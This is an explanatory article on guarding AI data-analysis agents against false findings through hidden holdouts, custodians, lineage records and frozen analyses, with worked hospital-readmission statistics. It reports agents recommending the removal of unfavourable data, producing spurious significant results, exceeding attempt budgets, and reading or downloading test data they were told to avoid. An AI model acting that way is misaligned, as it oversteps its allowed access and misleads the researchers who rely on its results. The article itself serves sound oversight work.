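# Hidden holdout tests and data lineage for AI agents that analyse scientific data

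## Why an agent's result needs data the agent has not seen

An analysis agent is a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word) with tools that let it read data, write and run code, and report a conclusion. Researchers have adopted such agents quickly. Most analysis agents are built on general-purpose programs called coding agents. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from February and March 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, regularly used coding agents.

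An agent can try hundreds of analyses on one dataset and report the one that looks best. The result may fit only the data the agent searched. The standard remedy is to keep some data back. The *search data* are the records the agent may inspect and reuse while it looks for an analysis. The *hidden holdout* is data that neither the agent nor the people steering it see until the analysis can no longer change. A *lineage record*, also called provenance, is a log that links each result to the data, code, model and steps that produced it. An outsider can use this log to check whether the holdout stayed hidden.

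### One session of an analysis agent

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it writes a request in a fixed format, such as a command to run a script. An ordinary program executes the request and adds the output to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes another request, and the loop continues until the model writes a final answer. A session is one run of this loop, from the first instruction to the final answer.

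Gunsilius and colleagues describe a typical analysis by an AI agent. A researcher who wants to know how a minimum wage affects employment puts the data files in a folder and gives the agent the question. The researcher may specify the statistical design in detail or just ask for something interesting. The agent inspects the files, then writes and runs code for a first estimate. After reading the output, it may change the sample, the outcome variable or the model and run the code again. Eventually it chooses one estimate to report.

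Some systems run many such loops in parallel. Kosmos, a system built at the company Edison Scientific, works for up to 12 hours on one question (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, *Kosmos*, 2025). An average run executes 42,000 lines of code across 166 data-analysis sessions and reads 1,500 papers. Independent scientists checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and judged 79.4% of them accurate. The figure was 85.5% for statements from data analysis and 57.9% for statements that interpreted and combined results.

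Those numbers are useful, but they mostly measure whether a second analyst reaches the same answer. Repeating a correct calculation on the same records gives the same answer even if the pattern is in those records only by chance.

### Ten false findings among 200 measurements

Suppose a group of 30 hospitals gives an agent 6,000 patient records. Each record holds 200 measurements from the patient's stay, such as blood tests, vital signs and drug doses. The hospitals ask the agent which measurements predict readmission, meaning a return to hospital after discharge.

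The agent tests each measurement and computes a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a relationship at least as strong as the observed one if the measurement had nothing to do with readmission. By convention, a p-value of 0.05 or less counts as significant.

Suppose that none of the 200 measurements predicts readmission and that the tests are independent. Each test still has a 5% chance of coming out significant, so the agent will get 200 × 0.05 = 10 false findings on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^200, or about 99.996%.

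With 200 independent tests and no real relationships, the smallest p-value falls below 0.01 about 87% of the time, so the best result will usually look better than "barely significant". If the agent reports only the measurement that produced it, with a sensible medical explanation, a reader cannot tell it from a discovery.

(Real measurements overlap: creatinine and urea both reflect kidney function. The expected number of false findings stays at 10, but they tend to arrive in clusters, so the chance of at least one is somewhat lower than 99.996%.)

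In fresh patients, a measurement with no real relationship to readmission again has a 5% chance of reaching significance, but half of that chance is for a result in the opposite direction, such as a link to low sodium when the agent had reported a link to high sodium. Each false finding therefore has only a 2.5% chance of reaching significance in the same direction. If the agent tests all ten on the fresh patients, the chance that at least one does so is about 22%.

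Fresh data also helps when some relationships are real. Suppose 5 of the 200 measurements do predict readmission and a test detects a real predictor 80% of the time. The search yields about 4 real findings and almost 10 false ones, so most of the agent's findings are false. After a second test on fresh data with the same 80% detection rate, about 3.2 real findings and 0.24 false ones remain.

A stricter threshold works well when the list of tests is fixed in advance. For 200 tests, dividing 0.05 by the number of tests gives a threshold of 0.00025, which brings the chance of any false finding back to 5% or less. But an agent seldom keeps to such a list. It may take logarithms, leave out patients under 65, or count readmissions within 90 days instead of 30. Three yes-or-no choices like these turn 200 tests into 1,600, which nobody listed beforehand. Gunsilius and colleagues saw agents apply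 corrections of this sort to their own results. The corrections did not restore the stated error rate, because the agents had looked at the data before deciding which analyses to correct for.

### Why the p-value fails when nobody cheats

If someone fixes an analysis without looking at the data, and no relationship exists, its p-value will be at or below 0.05 in at most 5% of samples. This guarantee is lost under *data-dependent selection*, which means choosing which analysis to report after seeing the results. The relevant chance is then that of p ≤ 0.05 *given that the agent chose to report this analysis*, which can be much higher than 5%.

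Even a mild preference for small p-values can raise the false-positive rate, as an example from Gunsilius and colleagues shows. An agent can report analysis A or analysis B. No real effect exists, so the p-value u of analysis A is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent reports A with probability 1 − u and otherwise reports B, so it is more likely to report A when u is small. Across all samples, it reports A half the time. The probability that it reports A and u is at most 0.05 is the integral of (1 − t) from 0 to 0.05, which is 0.04875. Dividing by one half gives 0.0975, so 9.75% of the reports of A are false positives, nearly twice the nominal 5%. An agent that ran two independent tests and reported the smaller p-value would have the same error rate.

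An analyst can run into this problem even with a single test. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) write y for the data and φ for the analyst's choices, such as which patients to exclude, which variables to adjust for, and which comparison to make. A preregistered test is T(y; φ), where the analyst publicly commits to the choices beforehand. Fishing is running many tests and reporting the best one. The case between these two is T(y; φ(y)), a single test whose details depend on the data.

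In the hospital example, the agent might plot readmission against sodium, notice a gap among older patients, and test sodium in patients over 65. It runs one test and gets p = 0.02. If the gap had appeared among younger patients, the agent would have tested those instead, with an equally good medical reason. Gelman and Loken think honest researchers do this routinely, and that talk of "fishing" leads these researchers to believe they have nothing to worry about.

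Gelman and Loken argue that a p-value calculation should account for what the analyst would have done with other samples that might have turned up, because a p-value is a statement about those samples. They grant that it is somewhat paradoxical to fault an analyst for tests that were never run, but their argument seems right. They also say that the problem would be minor where real differences are large, samples are big and measurements are precise.

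How bad does it get in practice? The psychologists Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, tried to measure the damage. They use the term *researcher degrees of freedom* for the many decisions that analysts leave open until they have seen some data. They simulated 15,000 samples with no effect in them, starting from two groups of 20 observations, and counted how often at least one reasonable analysis reached p < 0.05:

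| What the analyst may choose | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- |
| Either of two related outcomes, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 observations per group after a first look | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to adjust for gender | 11.7% |
| Which of three experimental conditions to compare | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment with 20 students and used the same freedoms to reach the false conclusion that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people almost a year and a half younger (p = 0.04). They attribute such false findings to ambiguity about the right analysis and the wish for a result, not to malice.

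Flexible analysis has contributed to published findings that fail to replicate. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, cites the large replication project of 2015, in which 97% of the original studies had reported significant results but only 36% of the replications did. Small samples and journals' preference for positive results also contributed to this gap.

A second round of analysis on the same data does not correct errors from the first. In a 1983 simulation known as Freedman's paradox, the analyst first keeps the variables that look significant and then fits a regression to only those variables. The regression shows significant relationships even when none exist. An agent does the same thing when it screens 200 hospital measurements and builds a model from the ten that look significant. A reader who sees only the final model cannot tell that the agent dropped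 the other 190.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) discuss this simulation in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* and explain why a holdout works. If the analysis is independent of the holdout, its score on the holdout is a valid estimate of how it performs on the wider population. The analysis is no longer independent if the analyst tries many models on the holdout and reports the best, or uses one holdout score to decide what to try next.

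People can also leak information about the holdout to the agent. A researcher who has seen the holdout might tell the agent to "look more closely at sodium", so the holdout must stay hidden from everyone who steers the agent. A *custodian*, who may be a person or an automated system, keeps the holdout and uses it to test a *frozen analysis*, which consists of the code, the claim and the criterion for passing, all fixed before the holdout is opened.

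### What is new with agents

Most of the above was written about people, and it applies to agents without much change. Three things do differ.

First, an agent makes it quick and easy to try another analysis. Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026), in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, describe an agent at Meta that helps staff interpret A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on different groups of users. Trying many metrics or time windows used to take hours of analyst time, which limited how many people would try. Now the agent can test a new one in seconds. Some staff asked it whether *any* seven-day period showed a significant effect. In a number of sessions, the agent itself recommended dropping days with unfavourable readings. Daley and colleagues do not give a rate, so it is hard to know how common this was, but Meta now audits finished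 sessions for it.

Vaccaro, writing about experiments in which language models are the subjects, attributes the danger to the combination of low cost and many defensible choices. Experiments on people also involve many choices, but each new attempt takes money and months. Machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their test sets and metrics are fixed. An agent analysing hospital records can rerun its analysis cheaply and has many choices about how to do it.

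In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) demonstrated how much those choices can change a result. They gave two agents the same US health survey data and required both to use defensible methods. One had to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer depressive symptoms, and the other had to find no such link. Both succeeded, with p = 0.0006 for the first and p = 0.855 for the second.

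The two agents disagreed more about significance than about the size of the effect. The first agent estimated a change of −0.0045 points on the depression scale per unit of vitamin D, which lies within the second agent's confidence interval of −0.0050 to +0.0060. Both agents had also been told which conclusion to reach, but agents can report false findings without such instructions. When Gunsilius and colleagues asked four agents for a compelling finding in simulated data that contained no effects, the agents reported significant results 54% to 98% of the time.

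Second, the agent searches over code. A conventional search runs through a menu, such as which of 20 variables to include, and a statistician can count the items. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, let an agent rewrite a script that combines professional forecasts of euro area growth. A fixed program scored every version by its typical forecast error, and the agent kept whatever improved the score. Three separate searches tried 661 versions in all. Shin then scored each winner on 36 later quarters, which he added only after the searches had ended. The table gives the error relative to a simple average of the forecasts, so anything below 1 is an improvement:

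| Search | On the search data | On the holdout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run 1 | 0.858 | 0.945 |
| Run 2 | 0.510 | 0.811 |
| Run 3 | 0.808 | 1.089 |

All three runs looked good on the search data but did less well on the holdout, where Run 3 did worse than the simple average. Run 3 could not have been singled out from the search data, where it looked better than Run 1. The holdout gains of Runs 1 and 2 are uncertain (p-values of 0.177 and 0.127) because 36 quarters is not much data. The instructions had also told the agent not to combine the given method with others. Run 2 still ended up with a ranking-based combination, an analysis nobody could have listed in advance and corrected for.

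The third difference, which favours the agent, is that software can log every step of its analysis. When a human analyst tries something, dislikes it and deletes it, usually no trace remains. Gelman and Loken could only argue about what researchers *would* have done with other data. An agent's commands and their outputs pass through a program that can save them all, and Shin could see from the log when each search began to drift from its instructions.

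### Did the result hold, and was the data unseen?

To decide whether to believe an agent's finding, a reader needs to know whether the result holds on held-out data and whether the agent really had not seen that data. The holdout test checks only the first.

In the hospital example, a measurement such as low sodium might pass the test on the withheld records. If the agent had no information about those records, a false finding had a 2.5% chance of passing. But if the agent had already read their readmission outcomes, perhaps because someone left the full file in its folder, it may have picked sodium partly because low sodium predicted readmission in those records. The 2.5% would then no longer apply, even though the test's output would look the same.

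The lineage record has to supply that information. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a research system of the same name that saves every action its agents take, keeps versions of the code and data, and lets a scientist trace a claim back to the analyses behind it. Kosmos likewise links each statement in its reports to a piece of code or a paper.

A link from a claim to its code shows where a number came from, but someone has to check separately whether the agent had access to the holdout. An audit of DiscoveryAgent's own records found a case where the system had accessed the test data while it was still developing a model. Some routes to the holdout leave no log entry. Shin points out that a language model may have learned about the holdout period in training, so the model's memory can contain data that is missing from the agent's folder.

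## Choosing what to withhold, and how much

Someone has to divide the data before the agent opens its first file, because after that the agent may already have seen records that would go into the holdout. Queen and colleagues fixed the test data for their two prediction tasks before any agent began exploring.

### Which records must stay together

The simplest split withholds records at random, say 2,000 of the 6,000 in the hospital example. But the records are not independent. If the hospitals file one record per stay, a patient who returns can have one record in the search data and another in the holdout. Patients at one hospital also share its staff, equipment and practices. A pattern that exists only by chance in the search data may therefore reappear in the holdout when both contain records from the same patient or hospital.

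The remedy is to keep whole groups on one side. The group that stays together is the *unit of splitting*, and the right unit depends on the claim:

| What the custodian withholds | Claim it tests | What both sides still share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random records | The pattern holds in other records from the same patients and hospitals | Patients with several stays, hospitals, time period |
| Whole patients | It holds for new patients at these hospitals | Each hospital's habits, time period |
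| Whole hospitals | It holds at other hospitals | Time period, national rules, patients who used two hospitals |
| A later period | It still holds at these hospitals next year | Hospitals, returning patients |
| A newly collected sample | It holds in data that did not exist during the search | Any sites, definitions and instruments that the new collection reuses |

An experiment in *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) suggests how much the choice of unit can matter. It tested detectors of made-up language model answers on a dataset with several questions about each of many scientists. Detectors were scored by AUROC, or AUC, which is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen made-up answer above a randomly chosen correct one (0.5 is guesswork, 1 is perfect). One detector scored 0.904 when questions were split at random, but 0.765 when all questions about a scientist stayed on the same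 side of the split. Part of that gap may come from a second change in the scoring procedure. Another detector fell only from 0.917 to 0.908, so the size of the drop depends on the detector as well as the split.

Splitting the data by patient still leaves patients from the same hospital on both sides of the split. If one hospital orders a certain blood test only for patients whom the staff already consider frail, the agent will find that having the test predicts readmission. The pattern will also hold for new patients at that hospital, so only data from other hospitals can show that it reflects a local habit.

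Withholding a later period tests whether a pattern still holds after changes in treatment, coding and patients. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured the effect of many splitting and preparation mistakes on public datasets. On 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, ignoring time order raised the AUC by 0.023 on average, but the effect was near zero where the data did not drift over time. For readmission within 30 days, the custodian should also leave a gap of at least 30 days between the earlier period and the holdout period. Otherwise, the outcome window for a patient discharged in late December would extend into a holdout period that starts in January.

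A newly collected sample is the cleanest choice, but it requires waiting for the data. Nobody could have looked at the sample during the search, and the language model could not have learned about it in training.

A stricter split isn't always better. If the 30 hospitals only want to use the finding on their own wards, withholding whole patients tests the right claim, while withholding whole hospitals would reject some patterns that are useful to them. The natural unit to withhold also differs between fields. Queen and colleagues withheld contiguous stretches of each protein in their protein task, so that a model could not score well by memorising what happens at neighbouring positions.

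### Records that only look separate

The two sides of a split can share data even when no unit appears on both. *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a project to recognise songs in live concert recordings. Each row of the dataset held a pair of performances, and no row appeared on both sides of the split. But performance A could be in both a training pair (A, B) and a held-out pair (A, C), so the model had already been trained on half of the held-out pair.

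To fix this, the custodian assigns individual performances to the two sides and forms pairs only within each side. With a third of the performances in the holdout, this discards about 4/9 of all possible pairs, because they have one member on each side. The same problem arises in the hospital data if an agent matches every readmitted patient with a similar patient who stayed home, because one patient can be the match for several others.

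Exact copies are common too. *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (2025) reports 2,491 inactive molecules that appear in both the training and validation sets of a drug discovery benchmark. Near-copies are harder to find. Meiklejohn points out that one concert may exist as a stream capture, an MP3 and a set of tracks cut at different points, all with different file hashes (short codes computed from a file's contents).

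Near-copies can also appear in different studies. *bioLeak* (2026), which presents software for finding leaks, describes a test on gene-expression data that held out each study in turn. The software's duplicate search still flagged 21,435 pairs of nearly identical samples. Many were probably repeat measurements within one study, which this kind of split keeps together, but some may have come from the same patient in different studies.

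One of the case studies by Queen and colleagues had an overlap of this kind. An astronomer and DiscoveryAgent tried 190 model configurations for identifying nearby galaxies from images and brightness measurements. The team then built a separate sample from the same sky surveys, retrained the chosen designs on one part of it and scored them on another. The two parts had no galaxies in common, but 26.7% of the test galaxies had also been in the data the agent used during the original research.

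The authors repeated the scoring without the shared galaxies. The models' ranking by AUROC did not change, and their performance did not change meaningfully. There was reason to expect this, because the models were fitted afresh to data without the test galaxies, so the overlap could improve their scores only by influencing the choice of design. Refitting does not provide this protection when an agent simply reports a pattern it found in the search data.

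In the hospital example, the same overlap would mean that 534 of the 2,000 withheld records (26.7%) are copies of records among the 4,000 that the agent searched. A false finding that was significant in the search data would then have about a 6% chance of passing the test in the same direction, more than double the 2.5% chance without overlap. The test would still filter out most false findings.

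The custodian therefore has to look for copies before the search begins, since only the custodian can see both sides of the split. Exact matching on patient identifiers catches returning patients. Finding near-copies requires comparing the records' contents for similarity. Each group of matches should then be kept together on one side.

Sometimes the withheld item is a program that checks results instead of a set of records. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Discovery Claims*, studied a system that designs RNA sequences to fold into given shapes, and used three computer programs to predict how each sequence folds. The system succeeded on 43 of 60 shapes according to the program it consulted while designing. A program it had not consulted confirmed only 2 of those 43, and only 1 of the 60 passed all three programs. Chen and colleagues add that the three programs share physical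 parameters, so even the withheld one could repeat the errors of the others. Similarly, splitting hospitals carefully would not solve the problem if they all recorded readmissions with the same faulty software.

### How much 2,000 records are worth

Suppose the custodian withholds 10 of the 30 hospitals, which means 2,000 records. Because patients at one hospital resemble each other, these records carry less information than 2,000 patients from 2,000 different hospitals would. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent records that would carry the same information. It equals the actual number divided by the *design effect*:

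design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of records per hospital. The within-hospital correlation ρ is 0 if patients at the same hospital are no more alike than patients at different hospitals, and 1 if they are identical. With m = 200 and ρ = 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.02 = 4.98, and the effective sample size is 2,000 / 4.98, or about 402.

The number of independent records strongly affects the test's *power*, the chance that a real relationship passes. Suppose a measurement's true correlation with readmission is 0.10. The standard error of a correlation is roughly 1/√n, which is 0.05 for 402 independent records and 0.022 for 2,000. To pass a two-sided 5% test, an estimate must be at least about 1.96 standard errors from zero. With 402 records, the true value is 2.0 standard errors from zero, so the finding passes about 52% of the time. With 2,000, the true value is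 4.5 standard errors from zero, and the finding passes about 99% of the time.

The test should probably treat the ten hospitals as ten data points. That raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.26 standard errors and lowers the power from 52% to about 43%.

The correlation between sodium and readmission is the average, over patients, of the product of the two values, each expressed as standard deviations from its mean. The ρ of 0.02 must therefore describe how alike these products are within a hospital, though it is easy to use the ρ for sodium or readmission alone by mistake. Suppose sodium and readmission each have a within-hospital correlation of 0.02, and the hospital differences in one are unrelated to those in the other. The ρ for the products is then only about 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, which gives a design effect of 1.08 and barely reduces the effective sample size.

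The products can reach 0.02 in two ways. The measurement may describe the hospital, such as its number of beds, and so be the same for all its patients. Or the relationship may vary between hospitals. In that case, a value of 0.02 corresponds to hospital-level correlations with an average of 0.10 and a standard deviation of about 0.14. The relationship would run in the opposite direction in roughly a quarter of hospitals, so it makes sense that ten hospitals are too few to settle the question.

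More patients from the same hospitals would help little, because with ρ = 0.02, ten hospitals are equivalent to at most 10 / 0.02 = 500 independent records, however many patients they contribute.

The custodian could instead withhold 2,000 patients spread evenly over all 30 hospitals, about 67 from each. The design effect falls to 2.3, the effective sample size rises to about 865, and the power rises to about 84%. But the search data then shares the peculiarities of those 30 hospitals, so the test can only show that a finding holds for new patients at the same hospitals, which is a weaker claim than that it holds at new ones.

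### What the search loses

The agent cannot learn from the records in the holdout. The table below uses the same 200 records per hospital, ρ = 0.02 and true correlation of 0.10, with the simpler threshold of 1.96. It counts the agent as finding the relationship if the correlation is significant at 5% in the search data.

| Hospitals withheld | Found in the search data | Passes the holdout test | Both |
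| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 94% | no test | no test |
| 5 | 89% | 29% | 26% |
| 10 | 81% | 52% | 42% |
| 15 | 69% | 69% | 48% |
| 20 | 52% | 81% | 42% |

An even split is therefore best here, but it still misses about half of the real relationships of this size. The earlier example assumed that the second test detects 80% of real predictors, which would take about 20 withheld hospitals.

A smaller holdout rejects more real findings but doesn't let through more false ones. The chance of a false pass is 2.5% whether the custodian withholds 5 hospitals or 20. In the earlier example with 5 real predictors, a holdout of 10 hospitals would still let through about 0.24 false findings, but only about 2.1 real ones instead of 3.2.

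At some point it throws away nearly all of them. Take six clinics with 50 patients each, and withhold two. The 100 withheld records are worth about 51 independent ones. A real correlation of 0.10 now passes in the right direction about 10% of the time, so it fails 90% of the time, while a false finding fails 97.5% of the time. A failed test tells the reader almost nothing, and the search has lost a third of its data. For effects of this size the holdout is useless, and the clinics would do better to collect more data or use a different check. (A correlation of 0.50 would still pass about 97% of the time, so "small" depends on the effect.)

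Holding out data also leaves small projects with less for diagnosis. Meiklejohn notes that concerts in the holdout cannot be used to find out why the model fails, and recommends debugging freely on the opened recordings while saving a smaller sealed set for one final candidate. In the hospital example, the custodian should do the power calculation before splitting the data. If a real effect would probably go undetected even with the best split, it is better to know that before the search than after a failed test.

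### Who keeps the holdout

The custodian should have no stake in the result and no part in directing the agent. For the hospital data, the obvious choice is the data office that already controls the records, since it can withhold those from ten hospitals when it releases the rest.

Telling an agent to avoid the test data is not enough. In the protein task, DiscoveryAgent accessed test data it had been told to avoid, and Kosmos fetched the labels from the internet. Both could do this because the data were public. Removing a public dataset from the agent's folder does not hide it, so the custodian must either block the agent's access to the source or withhold something that was never published.

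Institutions have withheld data in this way for years, usually for other reasons. The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), a US collection of medical images set up during the COVID-19 pandemic, publishes about 80% of the images it receives and sequesters the rest to evaluate algorithms. *Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC* (Baughan, Whitney and colleagues, 2023) describes how software divides each new batch. The software first compares the anonymous patient IDs with those from all earlier batches, and keeps returning patients and their new images in the part of the collection they were already in. It then sorts the remaining patients into groups with the same clinical site, image type, COVID status, race, age group, sex and ethnicity, and randomly splits each group 80 to 20 between the public and sequestered parts.

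The sorting makes the two parts similar. In 2,000 trial splits of 5,000 patients, it balanced most categories better than a purely random split did, but did not help with very rare ones. MIDRC can then draw a test set for a particular task from the sequestered part and score an algorithm without giving its developers direct access to the cases.

This is close to what an analysis agent needs. But MIDRC deliberately balances the clinical sites, so images from the same site can be in both parts. A pass supports a claim about new patients at those sites, but it is weaker evidence about sites that never contributed.

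OpenSAFELY is a service for research on patient records held by English general practices. As the Bennett Institute (2025) describes it, researchers write their code on their own computers using randomly generated dummy data, then publish the code and submit it as a job. The system runs the job on the real records inside a secure data centre, and a public website shows who requested each job, what it did and when. Researchers see summary tables and graphs inside the secure environment. Before any of these can leave, at least two trained people check that they do not identify a patient.

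Output checking adds a modest delay. According to the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025), most checks take under 30 minutes, and staff have completed most requests within seven days.

OpenSAFELY exists to protect privacy, which is slightly different from guarding a holdout. It discourages researchers from revising an analysis midway, but a team can still read its results, change the code and submit another job. A holdout's custodian would have to refuse the second job or at least count it, and the public job log would make counting easy.

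### What the agent may see before the test

The agent needs to know enough about the holdout to write code that runs on it. It can safely have the column names, units, permitted values, definitions of each measurement and rules for recording missing data. It should not have the holdout's averages, its readmission rate or plots of its contents, and neither should the people who write the agent's instructions.

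The agent can usually learn the format from the search data. Dummy records help where the holdout differs, for example if a withheld hospital reports sodium in other units. The custodian should generate them from the documentation, not from the holdout. OpenSAFELY's *What is dummy data?* warns that dummy data are often cleaner than real records, without the impossible dates and typing errors that can break a script, and may lack trends found in the real data.

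The missing trends are an advantage for a holdout. *Synthetic* data, by contrast, are artificial records that reproduce statistical properties of real ones. *Safe Data Technologies Validation Server Prototype* (Mendonca, Miller and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that uses such data to let researchers analyse confidential tax records. Researchers develop code on the synthetic records, and a server runs it on the real ones and returns results with random noise added. This suits research under privacy rules, but an agent that searched synthetic copies of a holdout would learn about the holdout.

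The prototype also lets researchers use part of a "privacy budget" to refine an analysis after seeing the first noisy results. Doing the same with a holdout would leak information about it. The prototype's developers list error messages as an unsolved problem, because a message detailed enough to fix a bug can reveal sensitive information. If code crashes on the holdout because a patient's age is 999, the custodian can tell the agent that the age column contains an invalid value. Printing the full record would reveal far more than the agent needs to fix the code.

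### Preparing the data without mixing it

Agents and researchers rarely analyse raw records. They first fill in missing values, rescale columns, drop outliers and select variables, and many of these steps depend on quantities computed from the data. If the hospitals prepare all 6,000 records together before splitting them, the search data will contain information from the holdout. The safe order is to split first, compute these quantities from the search data alone, and apply them unchanged to the holdout. For example, if the average sodium in the search data is 139, then 139 also replaces missing sodium values in the holdout.

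How much harm does the wrong order do? For some steps, practically none. Roth compared correct and leaky versions of the same workflow on up to 2,047 datasets and found that rescaling columns on the full data changed the AUC by roughly zero. The important distinction is whether a step uses the outcome or copies records:

| Step carried out before splitting | Average inflation of the AUC |
| --- | --- |
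| Rescaling columns | about 0.000 |
| Selecting columns by their link to the outcome, in datasets with many columns per row | 0.018 |
| Replacing each category with its average outcome | 0.021 |
| Duplicating rare cases to balance the data, 2,000 rows | 0.069 |
| The same, 50 rows | 0.247 |

These figures come from prediction models on data that mostly have no patient or hospital groups to keep together when splitting, so they are only a rough guide to other settings. They suggest that replacing each diagnosis code with the readmission rate of patients who have it is far more dangerous than rescaling sodium, so steps that use the outcome are the ones to check first. But an agent can write hundreds of lines of preparation code, and finding the lines that use the outcome is more work than splitting the raw records before any preparation.

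Intermediate files that the agent saves need the same care. Under Meiklejohn's rule, a derived file inherits the role of its sources, so a table computed partly from holdout records belongs with the holdout. After the faulty split of concert pairs and a separate measurement error, that project deleted 1,120 derived files. One of its integrity checks had passed only because both numbers it compared came from the same contaminated computation.

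## Freezing the analysis and scoring it once

Once the custodian has set the holdout aside, the agent can search the remaining data as freely as it likes, as long as the search ends before the test begins. Shin built a protocol for this from ordinary files and a general-purpose coding agent, starting from an open-source program called autoresearch. With a separate custodian added, the steps are:

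1. The researcher writes instructions that state the question, the files the agent may change and the number of attempts it may make.
2. The researcher writes an *evaluator*, a program that runs the agent's analysis on the search data and returns a score. The agent can run the evaluator but must not edit it.
3. The agent edits a single script and runs the evaluator on it.
4. The agent logs the script's version, its score and a one-line description. Only then does it keep the new version, if the score improved, or restore the old one.
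5. The agent repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has used up its attempts.
6. The researcher freezes the best script, together with the claim and the pass criterion, and sends all three to the custodian.
7. The custodian runs the frozen script on the holdout once and reports the result, whatever it is.

Allowing changes to only one script makes violations easy to spot, because anyone can compare the other files with the originals. Logging each attempt before discarding it keeps failures on record even if the session is interrupted. Software should also enforce the attempt budget. Shin's budget was about 200 attempts, but a program checked the count only between sessions, and all three searches exceeded it, the longest by 32. A counter inside the evaluator would have prevented this.

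Shin notes that if the evaluator rewarded small p-values, the loop would amount to automated p-hacking, or trying analyses until one is significant. Prediction error is a safer score. In the hospital example, the evaluator could fit each version on 15 of the 20 search hospitals and score it on the other five. Those five would still be search data, because the agent sees their score after every attempt.

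The idea of a custodian predates analysis agents. Fafchamps and Labonne (2017), in *Using Split Samples to Improve Inference on Causal Effects*, proposed that a third party split a dataset at random and give the researchers only one half. The researchers analyse it, present the results at seminars and revise the analysis for a journal's referees. After the journal accepts the paper, they receive the other half and apply the agreed method to it unchanged. The journal publishes those final results even if they are disappointing.

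Preregistration alone would not be enough here. It protects against p-hacking only if the data do not yet exist when the researcher commits to an analysis, as *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out. Agents mostly work on existing data, so the custodian has to prevent p-hacking by withholding some of the data from them.

### What to fix at the freeze

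At the freeze, the researcher writes down everything that could change the result. For a finding about sodium from the 20 search hospitals, the record might look like this:

| Item | Frozen entry |
| --- | --- |
| Code | Hash of the script, software versions, random seed |
| Exclusions | Patients under 18 and patients who died in hospital |
| Preparation | Replace missing sodium with 139, the search-data average |
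| Claim in words | In adults at hospitals like these, lower sodium goes with more readmissions within 30 days |
| Direction | Lower sodium, more readmissions |
| Smallest effect of interest | A correlation of 0.05 |
| Number of claims | One |
| Pass criterion | Two-sided p ≤ 0.05 in the stated direction |
| If the code crashes | The custodian may allow format repairs and logs each one |

Some systems freeze the analysis automatically. *CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework in which an agent turns a question about brain scans into a machine-readable plan. Software checks that the plan is complete and computes a hash of it before any program reads the outcome data. In one plan, the prediction is that the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, is smaller in people with dementia. The plan specifies the two groups, the datasets, the variables to adjust for and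 the number of comparisons (one). *TRIZ^a* (2026), a paper on guiding how agents evolve, uses a similar hash and treats any change to a frozen field as a new protocol. A hash is useful as evidence only if someone else had it before the test, so the researcher should send it to the custodian or publish it beforehand.

The record should include the number of claims because each extra claim is another chance of a false pass. In an example from Fafchamps and Labonne, researchers test 20 outcomes on the first half of the data and find seven that look significant. They then test only those seven on the second half and divide the significance threshold by seven. In the hospital example, dividing the threshold by seven would cut the power to detect a correlation of 0.10 from 52% to about 25%, so it is better to freeze few claims.

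### Criteria for predictions, effects and causes

For a prediction model, the custodian applies the model exactly as the researcher froze it. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, stress that refitting the model to the new data is not part of such a test. (A forecasting method may update its weights every quarter, but then the updating rule is part of the frozen code.)

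A single accuracy figure may not be enough, because the criterion should reflect the model's intended use. Riley and colleagues used data from 38,642 patients to test a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. It ranked patients well, with an AUC of 0.81, but its predicted risks above 20% were generally too high. A hospital that only wants to know which patients to see first could accept this model, while one that treats everyone above a 30% risk should also require accurate probabilities.

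It should also name a baseline. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) sets the smallest useful gain over the baseline before the agent starts. A result passes only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its gain reaches that value.

For an estimated effect, the custodian re-estimates it by running the same regression on the holdout. The criterion must specify how close the new estimate has to be to the claimed one, and the choice makes a large difference. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports repeat studies of 164 papers, with success rates ranging from 28.6% to 74.8% across 13 definitions of success. The most generous definition pooled the original data with the new data. A custodian who did this would be counting the search data again, so the verdict should use only the holdout.

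Requiring a minimum effect can also be useless or greatly reduce power. With ten withheld hospitals, a correlation must reach about 0.098 to be significant, so requiring an estimate of at least 0.05 adds nothing. Requiring the lower end of the interval to reach 0.05, as Ning and colleagues do for gains, would cut the power to detect a true correlation of 0.10 from 52% to about 17%. A strict minimum therefore makes sense only with a large holdout.

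Finding the same estimate in the holdout is not enough to support a causal claim. For example, heart failure can both lower a patient's sodium and lead to readmission. Low sodium would then be linked to readmission in the holdout too, even if correcting sodium did nothing to prevent readmission.

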